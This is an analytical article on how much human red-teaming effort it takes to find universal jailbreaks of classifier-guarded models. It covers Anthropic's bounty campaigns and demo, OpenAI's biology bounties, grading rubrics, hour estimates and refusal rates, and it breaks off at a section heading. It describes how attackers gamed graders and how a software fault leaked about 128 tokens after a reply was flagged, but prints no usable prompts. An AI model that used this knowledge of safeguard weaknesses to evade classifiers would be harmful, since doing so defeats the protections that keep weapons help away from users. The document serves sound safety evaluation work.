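# How much human red-teaming it takes to jailbreak well-defended language models, and what that effort can prove

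## What a universal jailbreak is and how the effort to find one is counted

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI language model that gets past the safeguards its developer has put in place to stop it from giving harmful help. Developers try to find jailbreaks before criminals do by red-teaming, which means asking people, often for pay, to attack the model and report what works. For a few subjects, above all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, some developers have made jailbreaks so hard to find that the effort required has become a common measure of how good the safeguards are.

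The figures for that effort can look contradictory because studies count hours differently and test different systems. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that outsiders spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a guarded version of Claude, Anthropic's model, and that nobody found a single method that worked on all ten test questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar programme against a later system of the same design, in which participants found four methods that worked on every question and reported needing 27 hours on average. The 3,000 hours include everybody's time, whereas the 27-hour average covers only the participants who succeeded. The two systems also differed enormously in how many harmless requests they refused.

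### How developers guard a model

The oldest safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. On its own, it does little to stop someone trying to get around it. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme against several versions of one model. The helpful-only version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to about 16% of them (the figure is low because many attackers had watered down their questions to get them through). The version with refusal training still gave harmful answers to about 14%.

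Classifiers did much better. A classifier flags or blocks harmful exchanges, and can be either a separate model or a small detector that reads the main model's internal state. An input classifier checks the user's prompt, while an output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it mid-sentence. On the same sample of prompts, an input classifier lowered the success rate from 14% to 2%, and adding an output classifier lowered it to 0.5%.

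Each of these classifiers checks only one side of the conversation, but a reply can look harmless when read without the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks both sides together. It needed about 50% more compute than the pair.

Two-stage screening brings the amount of computing back down. A classifier that needs little computing checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier that needs more. The first can flag freely, since a false alarm at that stage uses only a little extra computing and the user never notices. In the version Anthropic ran on live traffic in December 2025, the first stage was a detector that read the guarded model's internal state, which the model computes anyway, and it passed on about 5.5% of traffic. OpenAI also uses two tiers, but its first tier picks out exchanges by topic (biology,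 for instance), whereas Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak. Developers can also add other layers of defense. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists access controls and after-the-fact monitoring alongside training and classifiers.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Most jailbreaks get little harmful help from a model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's post about that model's cybersecurity safeguards, describes the mildest kind, which only gets the model to do something probably harmless that the developer blocks as a precaution. A narrow jailbreak gets real harmful help, but only on particular questions or in particular circumstances. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. Davies compares it to a reusable recipe in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about red-teaming at the UK government's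 AI Security Institute.

The definition reflects Sharma and colleagues' worry about a user without scientific training who wants to carry out a long technical process. They argue that a model would give this person significant help only under three conditions. The answers must be reliable, because the person cannot check them. The model must help with the vast majority of the questions, because the process has many steps and a single gap may end it. And the answers must be detailed and specific, because a general explanation of the process does not tell a novice what to do next.

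A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards may still produce wrong answers. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and it got 74.2% right. Under one jailbreak it got 49%, and under another it got 32.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. An expert might spot the wrong answers, but an expert also needs the model less. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the gap between the two jailbreaks suggests attackers can probably find others that do less damage to the model's abilities.

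Coverage matters because the chances of success on each question multiply. Suppose a process has ten steps, and a set of narrow jailbreaks gives a usable answer to each step with probability 60%, independently of the others. All ten answers are then usable with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. (The 60% comes from a similar illustration by Sharma and colleagues, who took it from their most successful red-teamer and also allowed for partial answers.) With a universal jailbreak, the steps are no longer independent, because a method that works on one will very likely work on the next.

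Researchers disagree on how many questions a jailbreak must succeed on to count as universal. Sharma and colleagues required all ten of theirs. Cunningham and colleagues required all eight of theirs, and separately counted "high-risk" findings, which succeed on more than five of the eight. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains. A method that succeeds on seven questions out of eight would count as universal by the FAR.AI threshold, but only as high-risk by Cunningham and colleagues' definition.

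The range of requests a jailbreak unlocks is also separate from how hard the jailbreak is to find. Anthropic scores the two separately in its draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, so a method that works on almost everything can score high for breadth but zero for discoverability if finding it takes months of specialist work.

### How graders decide that an answer counts

Organisers of a red-teaming programme write a short list of target questions, and participants try to find one method that gets the model to answer all of them. The success rate depends a good deal on which questions are chosen. In Sharma and colleagues' programme, more than thirty reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest.

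To establish a baseline, the organisers next put the target questions to an unguarded, helpful-only model. Another model uses its answers to write a rubric for each question, listing the harmful details such answers usually contain. A grading model then gives a participant's answer one point for each rubric item it contains. The answer counts if it scores at least half the average score of helpful-only answers. For example, if that average is ten points out of twelve, an answer needs at least five.

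This half-detail threshold is generous to the attacker, since half of a procedure may be no use to a novice. Attackers can also game it, because long answers pick up points through volume, and an answer to a harmless related question can score by sharing vocabulary with the harmful answer. One submission to Sharma and colleagues scored eight out of twelve without mentioning the toxin the question was about. They concluded that their participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than beaten the safeguards. This conclusion suits them because they built the safeguards, but the two examples they print do support it.

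Graders can also miss real successes. Timm and colleagues used three automatic graders, counted an answer as a success only if it passed all three, and compared the results with human labels on 600 attempts. The graders wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If those misses fell evenly across requests, a method that truly worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69% and fall short of the 75% threshold. Timm and colleagues' counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore probably somewhat too low.

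### Five measures of effort

Once a finding counts, there are at least five ways to state what it cost.

Campaign hours are the hours of all participants added together. Participants don't record their time as they work, so organisers estimate the total from usage logs. Sharma and colleagues divided time into short intervals and counted a participant as active in any interval with at least one query. They chose the interval length so that the totals matched the hours that 69 participants had reported in a survey. The result was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the paper's headline figure of 3,000 hours is cautious. People may overstate their own hours, which would push the whole estimate up. A bigger problem is that a beginner's hour counts the same as an expert's, and fifty people who each spend an hour trying the same well-known trick add fifty hours but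 very little information.

Finder's hours are the hours one successful person or team spent on the jailbreak they found, usually self-reported. An average of 27 finder's hours leaves out everyone who spent 27 hours, or 200, without finding a jailbreak, so it is not the time the next attacker should expect to need.

Government testers tend to use a third measure, expert hours to first success, which is how long a professional team takes to jailbreak the model. Davies reports about 10 minutes for one model and over seven hours for another that came out six months later, and calls this "a pretty rough metric". It is rough partly because it leaves out what the team already knows. The testers got the 10-minute result with a public attack they already had. The time also depends on the subject of the request. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes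 for other harmful requests.

Cunningham and colleagues prefer findings per thousand queries, a query being one request sent to the model, because their campaigns differed in size and a larger campaign will turn up more. The weakness of this measure is that it treats unequal queries as equal. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, make a related criticism of tests that allow a fixed number of queries and report only the share of attacks that succeed. If one model is always broken on the first attempt and another always on the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts reports a 100% success rate for both, despite the tenfold difference in effort. They point out that classical computer security measures a system's work factor, the amount of computation an adversary must spend to break it, and they propose counting the computing operations behind each attack in the same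 way. This suits attacks that a program carries out, but it doesn't measure the time a person spends thinking.

Effort can be measured in money, but different dollar figures measure different things. The maximum bounty (up to $15,000 in the first Anthropic programme and up to $35,000 later) is what the organiser thought would attract effort. The amount the organiser pays out depends on the rules for partial success. Timm and colleagues instead estimate the expected cost of trying random combinations of known techniques until one is universal. In July 2026 they put it at about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding the cost of building their toolkit. For models on which they found no universal combination, they can give only a lower bound.

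These measures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Two hundred people attack a guarded model for an average of ten hours each and send a total of 400,000 queries, at three cents per query. Only one of them, an experienced tester, finds anything. This tester gets a first harmful answer after six hours and, after thirty hours and 6,000 queries, has a method that succeeds on seven of the eight target questions. The organiser pays the tester a bounty of $20,000.

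| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Campaign hours | 2,000 |
| Finder's hours | 30 |
| Expert hours to first success, if the clock stops at the first harmful answer | 6 |
| Findings per thousand queries | 0.0025 |
| Cost of the finder's own queries | $180 |
| Cost of all queries in the campaign | $12,000 |
| Bounty | $20,000 |

Because the method failed on one question, the developer could truthfully say that 2,000 hours of attacks had produced no universal jailbreak. A critic could point out that one person needed thirty hours and $180 worth of queries to get harmful answers to nearly every question.

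### Why the refusal rate belongs beside every robustness figure

A developer can improve any of these figures by blocking more requests. A model that refuses everything is impossible to jailbreak, but nobody would use it. A robustness figure therefore means little without the refusal rate, which is the share of ordinary traffic that a safeguard blocks.

This helps explain the gap between 3,000 hours and 27. The system that Sharma and colleagues gave red-teamers refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, too much for anything but a research prototype. The later system, which was broken by four universal jailbreaks, refused 0.073%. The questions, bounties and underlying models also changed, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the roughly six-hundredfold drop in refusals. Sharma and colleagues also built a usable version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate,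 but they tested it on a stored collection of attacks, not against people who could adapt to it.

Before comparing the older pair of classifiers with the exchange classifier, Cunningham and colleagues tuned both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This kept either system from doing better simply by blocking more.

Developers sometimes decide that extra refusals are worth it. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that thousands of hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak and that many users have complained that the safeguards are too broad. An average over all traffic can greatly understate how often the safeguards block people who ask about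 the guarded subjects, because most people never do. Sharma and colleagues saw refusals rise more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and a chemist could be refused regularly by a system that blocks one request in two thousand overall.

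## Bounty campaigns against a single guarded model

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report in a product. Developers of guarded models have adapted the idea by offering prizes for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic ran two such campaigns on early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers and published detailed results for both. The first was private and lasted two months in 2024–25, and the second was public and lasted a week in February 2025. OpenAI has run similar bounties for biology since July 2025, but its announcements give only the rules.

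### The HackerOne programme

Anthropic ran the private campaign through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties for other firms. The campaign drew 800 applications. The form asked about jailbreaking experience and posed some open-ended questions, and Sharma and colleagues had an AI model, Claude 3 Opus, score the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. They invited 405 people, all but six through the application page. Most had jailbroken models before, and some described themselves as full-time bounty hunters.

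The organisers counted 183 participants as active, fewer than half of those invited. Each had made at least 15 queries and been blocked by the classifiers at least three times. They attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by an input classifier and an output classifier that Anthropic had trained from the same model. The organisers explained the system's architecture to participants and gave them ten questions about CBRN weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions it answered. Payouts totalled $95,000, or about $20 an hour, by the central estimate of the time people spent. Participants who got no answers earned only a small fee for filling in a survey.

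Participants submitted 113 reports. Of these, 17 were not applicable, nine attacked the wrong subject and two were replaced by resubmissions, which left 85. Participants had to supply their message identifiers. If a report passed on at least two questions, the organisers used the identifiers to retrieve the original exchanges and grade them again.

None of the 85 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's, though nine contained answers to more than six. Sharma and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, which required answers to match the helpful-only model's level of detail, and no report met it on more than five questions. When they pooled each participant's submissions, the most successful participant met it on six. The pooled figure better indicates what an attacker could do, because an attacker can switch methods between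 questions.

The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore depends on requiring answers to all ten questions. Under FAR.AI's threshold of more than 75% of requests, any of the nine best reports that reached eight questions would have counted as universal. On the stricter standard for detail, though, the best report would fail under either definition.

### Estimating the hours from usage logs

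The organisers estimated the hours by dividing the usage logs into intervals and crediting a participant with a whole interval for even a single query. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the interval length. Someone who sends queries at 10:02, 10:07 and 10:50 gets credit for 20 minutes of work with ten-minute intervals, but an hour with half-hour intervals.

The organisers based the length on their survey of 69 participants. They paid $50 for each response and told participants that the payment did not depend on how many hours they reported.

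Sharma and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the total by bootstrapping, which means repeating a calculation on many random resamples of the data to see how much the result varies. They drew 100,000 resamples of the survey respondents, and each time refitted the interval length and recalculated the total. They then tested the method in 1,000 trials, each time fitting the model to 45 respondents and predicting the combined hours of the other 24. A 90% range should contain the hours those 24 people reported in 90% of trials, but to achieve this the range had to cover about 99.9% of the bootstrap results. An ordinary 90% bootstrap range would have been much too narrow, probably because people differ a good deal in how long they work between queries.

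The range around the mean of 4,720 hours is wide, from 3,242 to 7,417, because this correction allows for the possibility that the people who answered the survey may, by chance, have been unrepresentative.

It doesn't allow for an error that all the respondents share. If they overstated their hours by a quarter, the mean estimate would fall to about 3,800. An overstatement of 57% would bring it down to 3,000. That would be a large error, but people can remember poorly how long they worked. The people who answered may also have worked differently from those who didn't, in which case an interval length that suits the first group would be wrong for the second.

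Automated queries could also distort an estimate of human effort. When Sharma and colleagues excluded queries that arrived at more than one and a half times the fastest manual rate, the mean changed by less than 150 hours. Automation therefore had little effect on the estimate, but the programme could still have included a good deal of automated attacking, because a script that sends thousands of queries in ten minutes adds only a few intervals to the total.

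The 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours in total, an average of about 26 hours each. The campaign tested what many people could each find in a few working days, and it is much weaker evidence of what one skilled team could do in several months.

### The public demo of February 2025

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to anyone who wanted to attack it. The demo had eight successive levels, each a question about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader showed users whether an answer contained enough detail to pass. Two days later, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to clear all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

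Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Sharma and colleagues judged that one of them, the two-person team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had found a universal jailbreak. They called another participant's jailbreak borderline because the attacker had to rework it for some questions and supply parts of the answer to the last one. The other two had detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, although only two had won the prizes it had announced.

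The number of people and hours behind this result depends on who counts as a participant. Sharma and colleagues wanted to measure the system against people with some skill at jailbreaking, so their main figures cover only the 339 people who passed at least one question. A footnote to their results gives figures for everyone who tried the demo.

| | Passed at least one question | All users |
|---|---|---|
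| People | 339 | 13,960 |
| Chats | more than 300,000 | more than 800,000 |
| Estimated hours | about 3,700 | more than 10,000 |
| Average hours per person | about 11 | about 0.7 |
| Hours per universal jailbreak found | about 3,700 | more than 10,000 |

The people left out of the main figures spent an average of just under half an hour each, and many were probably just curious. Excluding them makes sense for measuring serious effort, but the filter selects people by whether they succeeded, so it also removes anyone who worked hard for days without getting past the first level. That makes attackers look somewhat more efficient than they were. The HackerOne programme selected people by activity (15 queries and three blocks), so its total includes people who worked hard and failed. The demo's 3,700 hours and the earlier programme's 4,720 hours are therefore not quite comparable, even though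 both exclude most casual users.

The two campaigns used different questions, and the first covered all CBRN weapons while the second covered only chemical ones, so their results don't establish that a universal jailbreak takes around 4,000 hours. The systems probably differed too. The HackerOne participants attacked the prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic published no refusal rate for the demo system, but on the day the demo opened it announced its usable version, with far fewer refusals. That version also guarded against chemical weapons, so the demo probably ran it or something close to it. If so, the system that survived two months of attacks was too restrictive to sell, and a version fit for customers lasted five days.

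### How the rules shaped the results

Both campaigns gave attackers help that a criminal would not have. In the HackerOne programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed the half-detail threshold, and for most of the programme they could then revise the report once. In the demo, the grader gave feedback throughout. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who wanted to use the answers could test them only by following the instructions, which is slow and difficult. This suggests that a novice would need longer than the participants did. Lacking a grader matters less for getting past the classifiers, because any user can see when a classifier has stopped a reply. An expert could also judge many of the answers without a grader.

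The grader in the demo made mistakes as well, though they seem to have changed little. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Sharma and colleagues calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions, and most users who met a refusal reran it themselves. The organisers also regraded the work of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

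A larger distortion came from paying people according to a grader's score. The most successful HackerOne participants did well largely by exploiting the grading, as the previous section described. None of the top reports used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers. Sharma and colleagues take this as a good sign for the safeguards, because attackers target the weakest part of a system, which here was the grading. But it also weakens their headline claim. An hour spent raising a score with a long, harmless answer does little to test the classifiers, so the 3,000 hours of participation amounted to fewer than 3,000 hours of testing them, though nobody knows how many fewer.

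The payment rule also gave people a reason to stop early, because an answer earned its money once it reached half the detail of a helpful-only answer, and improving it further earned nothing. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people might have found more powerful attacks with enough incentive. The demo's winners appeared three or more days after Anthropic announced its prizes. The money may have drawn in better attackers, but it is equally possible that the problem took most of a week to solve.

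One HackerOne report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in the software around the classifiers. After the output classifier flagged a reply as harmful, the system could still send the user up to 128 more tokens (words or word fragments), or roughly a hundred words of English. The researchers did not count the report, because the classifier had worked correctly.

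That decision is reasonable in a paper about how to train classifiers. But it leaves out a failure that matters to someone who wants to know whether a product is safe, since an attacker gains just as much from faulty software as from a weak classifier. A more accurate summary of the first campaign is that participants found no universal jailbreak of the classifiers, but one of them found a way to get harmful text out of the system that contained them. Sharma and colleagues conclude that red-teamers should test the deployment as well.

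In the demo, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week so participants could keep working against the same target. A company with a live product could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and update the classifiers when it found a weakness. An attacker might then lose an account or a half-finished method after a few days of work, so the demo probably understates the effort needed against a well-run service. But leaving the classifiers unchanged makes the total hours easier to interpret. If the developer repaired them halfway through, the total would combine hours spent attacking two different systems and wouldn't measure the effort spent on either one.

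Real attackers also have some advantages over the participants. They don't face a deadline of a week or two months, and they can choose their own questions. Both campaigns tested a chatbot with preset questions, and Sharma and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other settings. The organisers selected the HackerOne participants partly for their ethics, so the participants differed in at least one way from the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

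### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI began its own series in July 2025 with *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which invited people with experience in red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk to attack ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks for its user. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the offer for OpenAI's next main model, and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) repeated it with changes. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the scheme a permanent private programme covering GPT-5.6 and later models.

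| Model | Announced | Questions | Prize for a universal jailbreak | Prize for answering all questions with several prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5.5, in the Codex Desktop app only | April 2026 | 5 | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July | None announced |
| GPT-5.6 and later models | July 2026 | Not announced | $50,000 | None announced |

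OpenAI's rules describe a narrower target than Anthropic's did. They ask for one prompt that gets answers to every question from a new chat, and since the GPT-5 round the attack must also avoid setting off moderation. The moderation requirement reflects how the safeguards work in practice, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes bans and account reviews as part of the defence. But an unclaimed prize would not show that the model's refusals had held, because participants might have broken them and been caught by the monitoring, or succeeded with a different prompt for each question.

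OpenAI's 2025 and April 2026 rules also reserved the main prize for the first winner, so a second person with a different universal jailbreak could receive only a smaller award at the company's discretion. Anthropic's HackerOne programme paid for each successful report, which gave participants a reason to keep working after someone else had succeeded. A contest that rewards mainly the first winner is a good way to establish whether a universal jailbreak exists, but it reveals little about how many there are. The number matters because a developer can repair one weakness much more easily than twenty.

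OpenAI has reduced the list from ten questions to five without explaining why. All else being equal, a shorter list makes the prize easier to win, because a method has fewer chances to fail. Success on five questions would also be weaker evidence than success on ten that the method works across a whole domain. How much weaker depends on the questions, which OpenAI keeps private.

People who find jailbreaks have few other ways to earn money from OpenAI. When OpenAI launched a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026, it excluded jailbreaks and directed researchers to its periodic private campaigns (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants to those campaigns must sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the three rounds whose terms OpenAI set out in full, the agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

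### What a non-disclosure rule costs as evidence

None of OpenAI's bounty announcements includes the results of an earlier round. The biology safeguards section of the GPT-5.5 system card describes tests by expert red-teamers but does not mention the bounties either. The experts could get the model itself to fail through sustained jailbreaking, but a classifier identified the most serious of these jailbreaks, and the final system blocked all the serious ones that OpenAI had verified. Blocking known attacks is weak evidence that the system would block new ones. OpenAI also does not give the number of testers, hours or findings. The safeguards section of the GPT-5.6 card has more on outside testing, including that four private organisations worked for over a month, but nothing on the biology bounties.

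There are strong reasons to keep successful prompts and the answers they produce secret. A prompt can be misused until the developer repairs the weakness, and the answers may contain the information the safeguards exist to withhold. Neither reason applies to totals. Anthropic published the number of participants, hours, reports and successes for its campaigns without printing a usable attack. In an update on its work with government testers, OpenAI similarly reported that the UK's AI Security Institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and described the kinds of repair that followed. The agreement restricts participants, so OpenAI remains free to publish a similar summary for its bounties.

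Without such a summary, outsiders can conclude very little from the fact that OpenAI ran the bounties. How much they should infer from its silence depends on how often the company publishes good and bad results. Suppose a reader thinks a campaign was equally likely to break the model or fail, and that the company would publish 60% of its good results and 20% of its bad ones. Silence should then raise the reader's estimate that somebody broke the model from 50% to 67%. If the company never publishes bounty results, the estimate should stay at 50%. OpenAI does publish some bad results. Its GPT-5.6 card, for example, reports that the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing up to then. That makes it harder to treat silence about the biology bounties as a sign that they went badly.

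A short announcement that nobody had won would not help much either. The most useful facts about Anthropic's first campaign complicate its headline result: nine reports answered more than six questions, the best participants exploited the grader, and a software fault let harmful text through. Anthropic disclosed all three voluntarily. Under OpenAI's agreement, a participant who knew of similar complications could not reveal them, even if they thought OpenAI had graded an answer wrongly or dismissed a real failure as a technical fault. Readers would have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account of a test of its own product.

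The agreement is less of a problem for using the bounties to improve the product, because OpenAI sees every report and can fix what participants find even if nobody else learns of it.

Outsiders can infer little from the rules alone, as the increase in the prize from $25,000 to $50,000 shows. OpenAI may have doubled it to attract more effort because nobody had won. It may just as well have paid a winner and decided that further jailbreaks were worth more, or raised the prize because its models had become more capable in biology. Its announcement mentions only its continuing efforts to strengthen safeguards, which fits all three explanations.

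## One bounty protocol applied to four successive defences

After the two early campaigns, Anthropic kept redesigning its classifiers and paying people to attack them. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published results for four successive systems that bounty participants had attacked under broadly similar rules. These results are the closest published work to a controlled comparison of defences against human attackers.

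Participants looked for a single method that would get the model to answer all eight CBRN questions at the half-detail threshold. Methods that met the threshold on at least six questions counted as high-risk findings.

### The four systems

The last-generation system used the same pair of input and output classifiers as the early campaigns. Anthropic then replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, and later put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a better one to form a two-stage cascade. The production system instead screens exchanges with a linear probe, a very simple detector that reads the guarded model's internal state. When the probe passes an exchange on to a separate classifier, the system combines their scores to decide whether to block it.

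| System | Guarded model | High-risk findings | Queries | Findings per 1,000 queries | Compute cost (last generation = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
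| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The counts in the table are much more informative than what Anthropic released at the time. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025), published when Claude Opus 4 came out, mentions only "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" from the bounty and other red-teaming. The bounty had just tested classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so that phrase probably covers at least some of the table's 13 high-risk findings, four of which were universal jailbreaks.

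### The fall in cost and refusals

The paper's clearest result is that the production system takes about a fortieth as much compute to run as the exchange classifier.

Moving from the exchange classifier to the cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4. An updated classifier alone accounted for a factor of three, and screening and other changes accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

The production system used less compute than the cascade mainly because its screening step needed almost none. The cascade's small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one, but it read everything, while the large one read only about 10% of traffic. The small classifier therefore accounted for about 77% of the total compute (0.33 out of 0.43). A probe avoids nearly all of this. For one of Google's open models, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need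 about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe also passed on only 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, which nearly halved the second stage's compute. Removing 77% of 27.8 and multiplying the rest by 0.55 gives 3.5, the figure in the table.

Anthropic reports in its summary of the paper that the production system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers. The 23.7% was measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, and any classifier's percentage is lower when measured against a model that needs more compute.

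Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. It gives a drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the usable system in the original paper. Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 conversations, whereas the 0.05% is a share of individual queries. If a user sends ten queries in one conversation and the system refuses one, the refusal rate is 100% by conversation and 10% by query, so part of the drop may come from the change of unit. Across the four systems in the table, refusals fell by about a third, and the production system refused somewhat more than the cascade.

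### Why 30 hours and 1,736 hours describe the same campaign

Participants reported how long they had spent developing each method they submitted.

| System | Findings | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Four universal jailbreaks | 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | One universal jailbreak | 100 hours |
| Two-stage cascade | Five high-risk findings | 33 hours on average |
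| Production system | One high-risk finding | 30 hours |

The 30 hours for the production system cover only the finder's time. The whole campaign took 1,736 hours of red-teaming, which Cunningham and colleagues estimated from usage logs with five-minute intervals.

Together, participants therefore spent 1,736 hours to produce one high-risk finding. Even if Anthropic had paid its maximum bounty of $35,000, that would have come to about $20 per hour of the campaign, although the finder would have earned more than $1,100 an hour.

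Cunningham and colleagues give campaign hours only for the production system, where participants sent about 114 queries an hour. At that pace, the 695,000 queries sent to the last-generation system would have taken roughly 6,100 hours. This estimate is very rough, because participants may have worked differently in that round. The participants who found the four universal jailbreaks spent 108 hours in total on them, less than 2% of that estimate.

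Successful participants are probably more skilled than the rest, and some may have done part of the work in an earlier round. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that the round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet began with researchers from the original programme, and that its participants then moved on to Claude Opus 4. Someone who had spent 100 hours attacking one system could adapt a method to the next and report only the time spent adapting it.

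### Discovery times do not rise steadily

The time needed to find a jailbreak did not rise steadily from one system to the next. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that the four participants who answered all eight questions in the public demo of February 2025 each needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. The average for universal jailbreaks then fell to 27 hours against the last-generation system, and the only universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

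The later figures of 33 and 30 hours are for high-risk findings, which require answers to only six questions, so they should be lower than times for universal jailbreaks against an equally strong system. The 100 hours are also one person's time. Cunningham and colleagues report that the production system's minimum discovery time, 30 hours, was the highest of the four. The exchange classifier's other high-risk finding must therefore have taken less than 30 hours, even though the universal one took 100.

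That highest minimum is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fastest of many findings will usually be faster than a single one. Suppose all four systems are equally hard to break, and the time each finding takes follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours, so that short times are common and very long ones rare. The fastest of *n* findings then takes 30/*n* hours on average, which is a little over two hours for the last generation's 13 findings, six hours for the cascade's five and 30 hours for the production system's one. The production system would tend to have the highest minimum even if it were no more robust than the others.

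### What else changed between rounds

Cunningham and colleagues prefer to measure findings per thousand queries. That rate fell by half with the exchange classifier, stayed level with the cascade and fell again with the production system. But Anthropic changed the terms of the bounty between the exchange classifier and the cascade.

It replaced four of the eight questions. In the original HackerOne programme, the success rate on the easiest question was about eight times that on the hardest, so changing the questions could easily raise or lower the number of findings by itself, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell which.

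Other changes probably made the test harder for the later systems. Anthropic raised the maximum bounty to $35,000 and paid a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail. It also gave participants the old questions and their grading rubrics to practise with, which improved the quality of submissions.

Two changes could have made the later systems look better than they were. Anthropic reduced its payments for methods that worked on fewer questions, so a participant whose method worked on six had less reason to submit it. It also replaced participants' limited credits with free queries, so they had less reason to be economical. Someone who used a script to send 200,000 useless queries to the production system would have halved its measured discovery rate without making it any safer. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users whom the classifiers blocked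 more than 5% of the time. That excludes people who were using the free access for other work, but not a persistent and unsuccessful attacker.

The guarded model changed as well, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 and then to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the original paper found that classifiers contribute far more to robustness than the model's refusals. That is reasonable as far as refusals go, but a more capable model may also be better at following the convoluted instructions that some jailbreaks depend on, which would make it harder for the later classifiers to prevent jailbreaks.

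The fairest comparisons are therefore between systems tested under the same terms. The exchange classifier had half the discovery rate of the last generation, although Anthropic had tuned both to refuse the same share of a public set of conversations. It also refused about half as much live traffic. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that a change of design made universal jailbreaks harder to find, but it rests on only two findings against the exchange classifier.

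The comparison between the cascade and the production system is less convincing. It sets five findings against one, so chance could explain much of the difference, and the production system refused more traffic. A separate experiment gives the new design some support. Cunningham and colleagues tested several classifiers, all tuned to the same refusal rate, on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human red-teaming. A probe combined with a separate classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone, apparently because the two tended to miss different attacks. The researchers chose how to weight the two scores using the same attacks they tested on, but equal weights did almost as well. Unlike the human campaigns, this experiment controls for the questions, the bounty and the guarded model, but stored attacks cannot adapt to a new defence.

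The exchange classifier and the cascade had almost identical discovery rates, but the rates come from rounds with different terms. They are consistent with Anthropic having made the system use much less compute without weakening it, and they are not evidence that it became stronger.

### Different wordings of success

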